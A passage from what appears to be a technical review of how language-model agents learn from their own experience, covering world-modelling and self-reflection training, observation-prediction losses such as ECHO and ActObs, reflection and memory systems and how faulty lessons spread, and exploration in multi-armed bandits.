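$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

The training data also includes the results of the expert's own actions, so in ALFWorld, eight alternative actions per state turned 21,031 expert state-action pairs into 189,279 examples. The model makes one pass through this data and then trains to imitate the expert's actions. The total number of updates is the same as for imitation alone.

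The second method, self-reflection, shows the model the expert's action, the alternatives and all their results, and asks it to explain why the expert's choice was better. The model then trains to produce the explanation $c_i^j$ followed by the expert's action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i).$$

These explanations are training data, unlike the written reflections that some agents reread while working. The prompt treats the expert's action as correct, so the model also generates justifications for poor expert actions. Some of the human demonstrations in WebShop were poor, so for this method the researchers kept only trajectories of fewer than 15 steps.

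The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as success rates in percent except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trips within a budget) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
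| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (simulated websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat imitation in all eight environments with a 3B and a 7B model, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. The rise from 4.9% to 8.5% on WebArena-Lite, for example, amounts to six more tasks out of 165. World modelling also raised a 70B Llama model from 13.3% to 16.4% on that benchmark, so the benefit is not confined to very small models.

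One comparison suggests that self-reflection helps because the model sees the results of alternative actions, rather than because it trains on extra text. When the 8B model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, training on those explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Self-reflection, which included those results, raised the score from 47.3% to 58.2%.

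The advantage persisted after later reinforcement learning. With GRPO added, the 8B model reached 80.5% on WebShop when it started from plain imitation, 91.4% from world modelling and 89.8% from self-reflection. With GRPO alone, it reached 0.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 64.8%. This is another case in which a Qwen model learned from reward alone and a Llama model did not.

Early Experience only partly removes the need for an expert. Every state it branches from lies on an expert's path, and the last stage still trains the agent to copy the expert's actions. The alternatives stop after one step, so the agent sees the immediate result of a mistake but never has to recover from it. Trying each alternative also requires resetting the environment to the expert's state. The method does reduce the number of demonstrations needed. With an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, both versions outperformed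 imitation learning trained on all of them, and in ALFWorld half were enough.

The description "reward-free" also needs a qualification. For WebArena, Tau-Bench and SearchQA, the researchers kept only successful expert trajectories, so a person or program must have judged which ones succeeded. Observations can themselves mention a reward. WebShop displays a score after a purchase, and one published training example refers to that score without giving the number.

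### ECHO: predicting the terminal during reinforcement learning

ECHO, the method of Shrivastava and colleagues, needs no expert states. The agent makes its own attempts, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the GRPO objective with its sign reversed, $y_k$ is the token at position $k$ of the attempt, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all observation positions. $\mathcal{O}'$ leaves out the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps and learned nothing more from them. $\lambda$ is set to 0.05. The extra computation is small because GRPO already runs the model over the whole transcript.

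The next table gives pass@1 in percent. The middle row shows results for an 8B model that was first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations by GLM-4.6, a larger model. The 100 held-out tasks are of the same kind as the training tasks.

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0: before | After GRPO | After ECHO | Held-out tasks: GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
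| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 | 60.3 | 65.0 |

ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at both model sizes. Out of 445 attempts, ECHO succeeded in 23 at 8B, compared with 12 for GRPO, and in 48 at 14B, compared with 23. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1. The 2.5-point gain at 8B could easily be chance, while the 5.6-point gain at 14B probably is not. The evidence for a gain at 8B is much stronger on the held-out tasks.

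The models learned to predict terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the loss per observation token on attempts by a 32B model, so that no model could do well just through familiarity with its own behavior. On the held-out tasks, the 8B model's loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 with ECHO, which corresponds to the typical probability of the correct token rising from 0.75 to 0.93. On a less familiar set of tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Training with GRPO alone barely changed the loss.

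The 8B model trained with ECHO and no demonstrations scored 63.7% on the held-out tasks, about the same as the model trained with both demonstrations and GRPO (63.5%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it closed half of the gap to that model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach both familiarity with the terminal, which an agent can learn from its own attempts, and strategy, such as which command to try first. This explanation is consistent with the results, but it is a guess.

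The researchers still used an expert to choose the training tasks, keeping only the 8,770 that GPT-5 solved at least once in 16 attempts. The agent never saw GPT-5's actions, so it still learned without expert trajectories. The comparison with GRPO is also fair, since both used the same tasks. But a developer without a stronger model would have to find another way to discard broken and impossible tasks, and might get lower scores.

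#### Training with the verifier switched off

Shrivastava and colleagues then took their strongest 8B ECHO model, dropped the GRPO term and trained it for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The success rate rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, by 10.0 points from about 11% on PyTerm, a new set of Python scripting tasks, and by 5.2 points on a set of mixed terminal tasks. It fell by 3.9 points on a fourth set, TBLite.

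The difference may come from how much useful information appears in the terminal. A failing Python script prints an error that often points to the faulty line. TBLite tasks depend more on configuration files and running processes that never appear on the screen, so predicting the output helps less in choosing the next action.

These runs are weaker evidence for learning without reward than they appear. The model had already trained for 500 steps with a verifier. The published figures are also the best results during the extra training, so they are somewhat optimistic. On the three unfamiliar sets, the researchers discarded every attempt that contained an invalid command, because otherwise the model learned to predict its own malfunctions. That filter selects better attempts, even though it does not check whether a task succeeded.

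### When prediction crowds out the task

The weight $\lambda$ has to stay small. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. For example, an agent could run `echo done` or repeat a command it has already run ten times.

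It is less obvious how training gets there. Let $\ell_\theta(\tau)$ be the prediction loss on one attempt. The exact gradient of its average over the agent's attempts has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

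Descending along the first term improves the predictions for attempts already made. Descending along the second makes attempts with predictable results more likely, just as the policy gradient makes rewarded attempts more likely. ECHO uses only the first term, so it never directly makes commands with predictable results more likely.

The collapse probably arises indirectly. Prediction and action share weights, so a large prediction update also disturbs the choice of actions. If the agent happens to drift toward repetitive commands, the prediction loss falls and does not correct the drift. The reward term should correct it, but this term is small compared with the prediction loss and becomes zero when all attempts in a group fail.

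*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lowers the weight on the observation-prediction loss as the agent succeeds more often. The weight for each group of attempts is 1 minus the average reward divided by the maximum reward, so it is 0.75 when two of eight attempts succeed and 0 when all eight do. The paper also replaces $-\log p$ with $1 - p$ for each observation token, because much of the gradient from an ordinary prediction loss comes from tokens that can't be predicted, such as product codes. For a token with probability 0.01, this reduces the size of the gradient on the model's raw score for that token from 0.99 to about 0.01. With these and other changes, ALFWorld scores rose from 70.0% under plain GRPO to 77.9% for a 1.5B model, and from 77.6% to 80.6% for a 7B model.

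Other methods change what the model predicts. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to select the parts of an observation worth predicting. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that observations are long and noisy and reach only one step ahead, so their model predicts its own next several actions in successful attempts. This makes training depend on reward again, because failed attempts contribute nothing to the forecast. They report that the model learned ScienceWorld with up to 1.9 times the sample efficiency of ECHO.

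### ActObs: observation prediction during imitation

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, move the prediction to an earlier stage. Their method, ActObs, fine-tunes a model on expert trajectories but includes the terminal's replies in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}) + \lambda \sum_{k \in \mathcal{O}} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|}.$$

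Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of token positions the expert wrote. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. ActObs uses $\lambda = 1$, twenty times ECHO's weight, but the expert also supervises every action token directly, so prediction does not have to compete with a sparse reward. Because the model trains on expert trajectories, 50,000 of them by DeepSeek-V3.2, this is imitation learning. It is relevant here because of what happens when the model later explores by itself.

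Each cell below gives pass@1 and pass@16 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in percent.

| Model and fine-tuning loss | After fine-tuning | Then GRPO | Or then ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 4.5 / 16.9 | 5.6 / 18.0 | 5.9 / 18.0 |
| 4B, actions and observations | 4.4 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 19.1 | 5.9 / 20.2 |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2 / 24.7 | 12.3 / 23.6 | 9.6 / 25.8 |
| 8B, actions and observations | 7.9 / 22.5 | 11.0 / 27.0 | 11.4 / 24.7 |

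Before GRPO, ActObs did not improve the fine-tuned models, and the 8B model was slightly worse with it. After GRPO, the 4B ActObs model was 1.6 points ahead at pass@1, nearly three standard errors of the difference, but solved only one more task at pass@16. The 8B ActObs model was 1.3 points behind at pass@1 but 3.4 points ahead at pass@16, where it solved 24 tasks instead of 21. Both 8B differences are just under two standard errors. A developer would prefer the 8B ActObs model only if they could check several attempts.

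The likely reason is that the ActObs model still tries a wider range of commands. Fine-tuning on actions alone made the model worse at predicting the terminal's output, while ActObs preserved that ability. After GRPO, the ActObs model also spread its probabilities more widely (higher entropy, a common sign of exploration), mostly over the later parts of a command, such as options and file paths. One task that only the ActObs model solved required starting a virtual machine. The model changed one launch setting at a time and raised the memory from 128 to 512 and then 1,024 megabytes. Making the action-only model's choices more random did not produce the same benefit.

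Several controls narrow down the explanation. An 8B model trained only on observations solved no tasks, so predicting observations cannot replace learning to act. Pairing the actions with observations from other trajectories cut pass@1 after fine-tuning from 7.9% to 3.7%, but replacing the observations with unrelated computer logs left it at 7.9%. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues do not report reinforcement learning starting from the models in the last two controls, so it remains open whether the later gains require true observations or whether other text would also keep the model from becoming too narrow.

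Another control trained on observations first and actions second, the order used in Early Experience. After GRPO, its pass@16 was no better than that of training on actions alone, at either size. This is compatible with the Early Experience results, because Early Experience trains agents to predict the results of actions the expert did not take, whereas this control only reused the expert's own trajectories.

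### Why the results for ECHO differ

In the ActObs experiments, ECHO helped much less than originally reported. With models first fine-tuned on actions only, it raised pass@1 over GRPO from 5.6% to 5.9% at 4B but lowered it from 12.3% to 9.6% at 8B. The 8B drop is almost four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts, although the standard error does not include variation between training runs. But 8B pass@16 rose from 23.6% to 25.8%, and the 8B score on separate code-editing tasks rose from 12.7% to 14.8%.

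Whether the models had already trained on demonstrations explains part of the disagreement. ECHO's large gains on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from models that had not. For the model that had trained on 15,000 demonstrations, Shrivastava and colleagues found a gain of only 0.23 points over GRPO, or one additional success in 445 attempts. The ActObs experiments started from models that had trained on 50,000 demonstrations. Predicting the output during reinforcement learning adds less if demonstrations have already made a model familiar with terminals.

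The setups differ in other ways too. The ECHO runs lasted 500 steps on 8,770 tasks, and the ActObs runs lasted 135 steps on 2,392. ActObs used a prediction weight of 0.05. The ECHO paper's main text gives the same value for all runs, but its list of settings gives 0.02 for the model with demonstrations, so 0.05 may have been too high for a model that starts with demonstrations. The tests also differed. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 1.57% in one paper and 2.7% in the other, a difference as large as the whole gain from GRPO that the ECHO paper reports at that model size.

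Results outside the terminal are mixed. Lu and colleagues also started without demonstrations and found gains from their modified version of the loss. Yu and colleagues report that their method was up to 1.9 times as sample-efficient as ECHO on ScienceWorld and up to 2.0 times as sample-efficient as GRPO, which suggests that ECHO was hardly more sample-efficient than GRPO there. On present evidence, predicting observations during reinforcement learning is worth trying when a model has had no demonstrations from the environment, but is less certain to help after many. Settling this would require training the same model from both starting points, with the same tasks and several runs of each.

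## Learning through written reflections and memory

Training on observations stores what an agent learns in the model's weights. An agent can also learn without changing the weights, by writing a short lesson after an attempt and reading it before the next one. *CrystalMem* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that writes experience into external memory and retrieves it while working. Developers can use this method with proprietary models whose weights they cannot change, and people can read and edit the lessons. However, the lessons are only as good as the model's judgement of its own attempts, and one wrong lesson can affect many later tasks.

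### Memory, context and documents

Let $m$ be the text in memory. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid m, h_t)$, and learning changes $m$ instead of $\theta$. Deleting $m$ restores the agent's initial policy.

Memory counts as learning when its contents depend on the agent's earlier attempts. An agent that only rereads transcripts of its old attempts is therefore learning, even if it never writes a lesson. A longer context alone does not meet this criterion, because it only lets the model read more of the current history $h_t$, which ends with the attempt. Retrieval from fixed documents, such as the manual for `grep`, does not meet it either, because the documents stay the same whatever the agent does.

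### From one attempt to the next

In the log-counting task, the agent uses `grep` on two compressed files, wrongly gets a count of zero for each and earns a reward of 0. The model then receives the transcript and the verdict and writes a lesson, ideally "`grep` finds nothing in compressed logs, so use `zgrep`". The harness saves the lesson with a description of the task. When a similar task comes up, the harness finds the lesson, usually by comparing task descriptions, and adds it to the prompt. The agent uses `zgrep` and succeeds, and the model can draw further lessons from the new transcript.

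Writing the lesson is the hard part, because the verdict doesn't identify the wrong row, and the model could just as easily conclude that the file needed a header. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) warns that a model that can't interpret its feedback will store misleading experience.

Some designers try to prevent this with rules in the prompt. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), the model receives several attempts at one task, labelled as successes or failures, and must rely on the successes when the attempts conflict. If every attempt failed, it may write only a warning or a check, not a recommended answer.

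### The systems of 2023

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent retry the same task with up to three of its own reflections in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a simple rule made the agent stop and reflect if it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. With GPT-3 models, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished 22 percentage points lower.

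The 130 tasks are those solved in at least one trial, so the figure resembles pass@12 more than an ordinary success rate. The prompt also contained two example trajectories, so the agent had some demonstrations to read. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles, a written reflection added 8 points compared with simply rereading the last attempt.

The agent in *ExpeL* (2023) gathers experience on training tasks and extracts general insights from it to use on new tasks. The model can add, edit, upvote or downvote an insight, and an insight is deleted when its score reaches zero. Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, instead saves its skills as short programs. *GenericAgent* (2026) continues this approach by turning common subtasks into written procedures and reusable scripts, which it stores only after a separate consolidation step.

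### How much to remember

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes altk-evolve, an open-source memory system from IBM. A language model attempts training tasks, an evaluation program judges the results, and the same model writes one to three lessons per attempt. The model then merges lessons that give essentially the same advice into "guidelines". On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 attempts and merged them into 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

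Putting all 191 guidelines in the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on 168 test tasks from 79.8% to 89.3%. An earlier version of the system condensed the lessons into 12 rules, which added only 2.9 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from specific advice that a summary would leave out.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% when given all its guidelines, and to 55.4% when given about 29 selected for each task. The 55.4% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test tasks to choose the best selection method. GPT-5.5 rose from 92.3% to 95.2%, a gain of about five tasks, which is no more than the variation the researchers expect between identical runs.

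Memory systems are hard to compare because their harnesses differ. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which maintains a growing "playbook" of advice, reached 80.4% with the same DeepSeek model, but the model scored only 72.0% in ACE's harness without memory. ACE therefore gained 8.4 points, practically the same as altk-evolve's 9.5.

Products now include such systems. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and edits the agents' memory. Developers can require human approval for these edits. The legal software company Harvey found that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests, but the announcement gives no starting rate, so the absolute gain is hard to judge.

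The 2023 methods still help some recent models but make others worse. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested ExpeL on new ALFWorld tasks. ExpeL raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered that of Llama-4-Scout from 29.3% to 7.2%.

### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

Lessons in memory take up space in every later prompt. DeepSeek's 191 guidelines, for example, increased token use by 78%. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use reflections during training and then train the model to do without them. For each task $x$, their method (ERL) proceeds as follows:

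1. The model makes a first attempt $y^{(1)}$, and the environment returns written feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is too low, the model writes a reflection $\Delta$. It sees the task, the attempt, the feedback, the reward and a memory of reflections that helped before.
3. The model makes a second attempt $y^{(2)}$ with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward $r^{(2)}$ as its own, and it enters the memory if that reward is high enough.
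4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection.
5. The model trains to reproduce successful second attempts from the task alone.

The last step, called internalisation, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(r^{(2)} > 0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^{(2)} \mid x)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a rewarded attempt and 0 otherwise. The reflection $\Delta$ is missing from the condition, so the model has to learn the better behaviour without reading the advice.

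This is supervised fine-tuning on the agent's own successes, but the reflection can produce successes that the agent would hardly ever reach from the task alone. For example, if the agent always uses `grep` on the logs and fails, neither GRPO nor a filter for successes has anything to learn from. Given feedback that two counts are wrong, the agent may write a reflection proposing to look at the compressed files. Internalisation then makes `zgrep` more likely even without the reflection. EMPO2 also trains with a written memory, used for exploration.

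Shi and colleagues compared ERL with GRPO on Frozen Lake, Sokoban and a version of HotPotQA with a search tool. In the two grid games, the agents received only the observations and the available actions, not the rules. To keep the computation similar, the researchers used ten attempts per task for GRPO, and five first and five second attempts for ERL. The table shows the final average reward, where 1 is the maximum. In the version of ERL without reflections, the model received its first attempt and a general instruction to do better.

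| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without reflections | ERL without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotPotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotPotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

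ERL did best where GRPO almost never succeeded, at least with Qwen. In Sokoban, however, Qwen reached 0.59 without written reflections, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning from a second attempt made after seeing the first. In Frozen Lake, the version without reflections did worse than GRPO, so the reflections contributed there.

Memory of earlier reflections made little difference. Removing it slightly raised Olmo's reward in Sokoban, perhaps because inaccurate early reflections had stayed in memory.

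### Can a model correct itself?

To learn from its own reflections, a model must notice that an attempt failed, locate the mistake and find a better action. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) divides self-correction into the same three abilities. For learning across tasks, the lesson must also be true in the situations where the agent later applies it.

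Models often fail to detect their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented errors either as the model's own work or as someone else's and counted words that usually introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "but". Errors attributed to someone else triggered 179.5% more of these words on one set of maths problems and 73.6% more on another. Adding such a word to the model's own answer often prompted a correction, so the models could correct these errors but did not do so unprompted.

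Locating the mistake is also difficult. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) summarises research in which models could repair an error once they knew where it was but could not find it themselves. Finding a better action is therefore the best supported of the three steps.

Revision without outside feedback can lower accuracy, because the model may replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the model corrects 20% of the wrong ones but makes 10% of the correct ones wrong. It gains six correct answers and loses seven. If someone tells the model which answers are wrong, it revises only those and gains six.

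*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that some reported improvements depended on feedback about whether an answer was correct. In Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment, for example, the environment compared each answer with the correct one before the agent tried again.

Some evidence is positive. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found considerable gains from self-correction both without outside information and with it, although the gains were steadier with it. Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose remaining errors are deeper, so greater ability does not by itself remove the difficulty of self-correction.

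These studies mostly concern single answers, whereas an agent gets outside feedback from its environment after every action. A failed command is hard to overlook, unlike the false zeros from `grep`. In Early Experience, too, explanations improved the agent only when the model had seen the results of the alternative actions.

Developers can add an outside check. For example, Anthropic's agents can send their work to a separate grader that applies written criteria without seeing the agent's reasoning. In the company's tests, this raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop.

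### How a wrong lesson spreads

altk-evolve gave its agent a guideline to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. When it received five items, it took this for the last page and missed the rest, so it failed a task it had solved without memory. The system had derived the guideline independently from many attempts, so its count of supporting lessons made the guideline look reliable. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand, instructing the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

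Wang, Panaganti and Zhou measured the immediate effect of wrong advice on 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of them without advice, 40% with useful advice and 20% with deliberately wrong advice on the same subjects. The immediate effect of the wrong advice was small, since the model solved only about one task fewer than it did without advice.

The damage can grow when an agent writes new lessons from attempts that followed old ones. An agent that has read the faulty page rule stops after the first page, and its transcripts record this. If it later writes lessons from those transcripts, it may produce the same rule again, even after someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that, in most of the six settings they examined, lessons looked harmful more often when their predecessor did. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks could cause both lessons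 to look harmful.

Raw records can spread errors in the same way. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents based on GPT-4o-mini that looked up similar past cases before each task. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records, and the table gives success rates in percent under different rules for adding new ones.

| New records the agent kept | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
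|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none, most clearly for the driving agent. The agents tended to copy the record they looked up, including its mistakes, and then stored the result as a new record.

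Repeated rewriting can also spoil lessons that come from correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The model repeatedly updated its lessons with the correct solutions available. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, its average success rate was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Selecting puzzles the model could already solve favours the result without memory, so the fall between the first and tenth rounds is better evidence that repeated updating does harm.

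Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three causes. The model combined lessons from unrelated puzzles, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew overly narrow rules when it saw many similar examples.

More capable models also improved and then declined when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory. Each peak is the best of several measurements, so chance probably accounts for part of each fall.

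### Checking, deleting and discarding lessons

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, test each lesson before storing it. After an attempt, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad in hindsight and writes a lesson about it. Their method, Anchor, then calculates the model's action probabilities at that decision twice, once with the lesson in the prompt ($P^m$) and once without it ($P$). The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

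$$M = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar P) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P^m \,\|\, \bar P), \qquad \bar P = \tfrac12(P + P^m),$$

which is 0 when the lesson changes nothing and at most 1 bit. A lesson from a good decision needs at least 0.05 bits, must make the original action more likely and must leave it as the model's first choice. A lesson from a bad decision needs at least 0.12 bits and must make the action less likely or put another action first.

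Suppose an agent chooses between `grep` and `zgrep` with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and a lesson from a failed attempt reverses them. The divergence between the old and new probabilities is 0.19 bits and `grep` has become less likely, so Anchor keeps the lesson. A lesson about header rows would barely change either probability, so Anchor would reject it.

With Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, the success rate was 61.2% without memory and 73.4% when the agent kept every lesson. Requiring a large enough change raised the success rate only to 74.9%. Adding the test of direction raised it to 96.3%, and the agent kept 41% fewer lessons than it did without any filtering.

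Anchor's test can pass a false lesson, such as one against a good decision that the model wrongly labeled as bad. In ALFWorld, the test checks only the first token of an action, usually the verb, so it can miss advice about the wrong object. Anchor also needs a list of possible actions, which a command line does not provide.

Deleting bad records later works only if the judge is reliable. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had often preceded poor results. With the correct answers as the judge, the network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, the score fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the judge sometimes removed useful records.

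Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose an agent that keeps transcripts of past attempts and uses similar ones to write advice for the current task, then deletes the advice after one use. On ALFWorld, this gave Llama-4-Scout a success rate of 54.7%, compared with 26.7% when it stored the advice. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. On WebShop, filtering stored lessons with GPT-5.5 raised one system's score from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the filtered lessons to the system that deleted its advice lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

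These results seem to conflict with altk-evolve, which stored its lessons and gained from them. This is probably because altk-evolve collected its lessons from one fixed set of attempts, so earlier lessons had not influenced the transcripts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a similar difference on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory. The model still solved all of them with lessons written from the whole set at once, but only 52.6% after ten rounds of updating the lessons puzzle by puzzle. A developer who wants to store lessons should therefore keep the original transcripts and occasionally rewrite the lessons from them, preferably using attempts made without the old lessons.

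## What exploration is and how well language-model agents do it

Rewards, observations and written lessons all come from actions the agent has taken. An agent that never tries `zgrep` on a compressed log gets no direct evidence that it works. Exploration means trying something to find out what happens. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, describe it as deliberately gathering information to compare alternatives, even if that means choosing an option that looks worse in the short term.

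In the log-counting task, the agent could run `file`, a command that identifies a file's format, on the two logs with an unusual extension. This uses up a turn without counting any errors, but it shows that the files are compressed. Exploitation means acting on what the agent already knows, such as by counting with `grep` straight away.

### What does not count as exploration

Random sampling sometimes produces an unusual action whose result may be informative. But the agent did not choose the action for its information, and may repeat it by chance when it no longer needs the information. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 so that any exploration that remains is deliberate.

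High entropy is not exploration either. An agent that always chooses between two commands by tossing a coin has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for two options, but never uses what it learns. A rule that always makes the same choice after the same history can explore very well despite having zero entropy, as the next example shows.

Entropy over tokens is even less informative, because many different strings perform the same action. For example, `grep -c ERROR` and `grep --count ERROR` return the same number, so a model that alternates between them varies its wording without learning anything new.

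Searching with a known model of the environment may produce a better plan, but it isn't exploration because it reveals no new facts about the environment. The two can look alike when, for example, a Sokoban player who sees the whole grid and knows the rules works through thousands of move sequences before touching a box.

A more direct measure is Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, which *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines as the share of preselected places, objects and states an agent discovers.

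### Two arms and a greedy agent

The simplest problem that requires exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round the agent chooses one of several arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent sees the result only for the arm it chose.

Suppose arm A succeeds 60% of the time and arm B 40%. A greedy agent tries each once, then always picks the arm with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A fails its first try and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0 however often B fails later, so the agent never tries A again.

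The agent can also get stuck when both arms fail at first, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it breaks ties at random, B is the first to succeed in 40% of those cases, which adds 0.096 to the probability of getting stuck. The agent therefore gets stuck on the worse arm in at least 25.6% of runs. Each of these runs loses an average of 0.2 successes per round, so the average loss across all runs is about 50 successes over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

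An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the version used by Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, the agent chooses the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average result of arm $i$, $n_i$ the number of times the agent has chosen it, $t$ the number of choices so far, and $c = 1$. Take the unlucky start again, and let B fail its next two tries.

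| Choices so far | A's successes | A's score | B's successes | B's score | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.83 | 1 of 1 | 1.83 | B |
| 3 | 0 of 1 | 1.05 | 1 of 2 | 1.24 | B |
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 1.18 | 1 of 3 | 1.01 | A |

Under this rule, the agent returns to A on the fifth choice, although A has never succeeded. Even if B had succeeded every time, the agent would have returned to A on the eleventh choice, because A's bonus grows with $t$ while $n_A$ stays at 1. As the agent gathers results, the bonuses shrink and it tests the worse arm less often.

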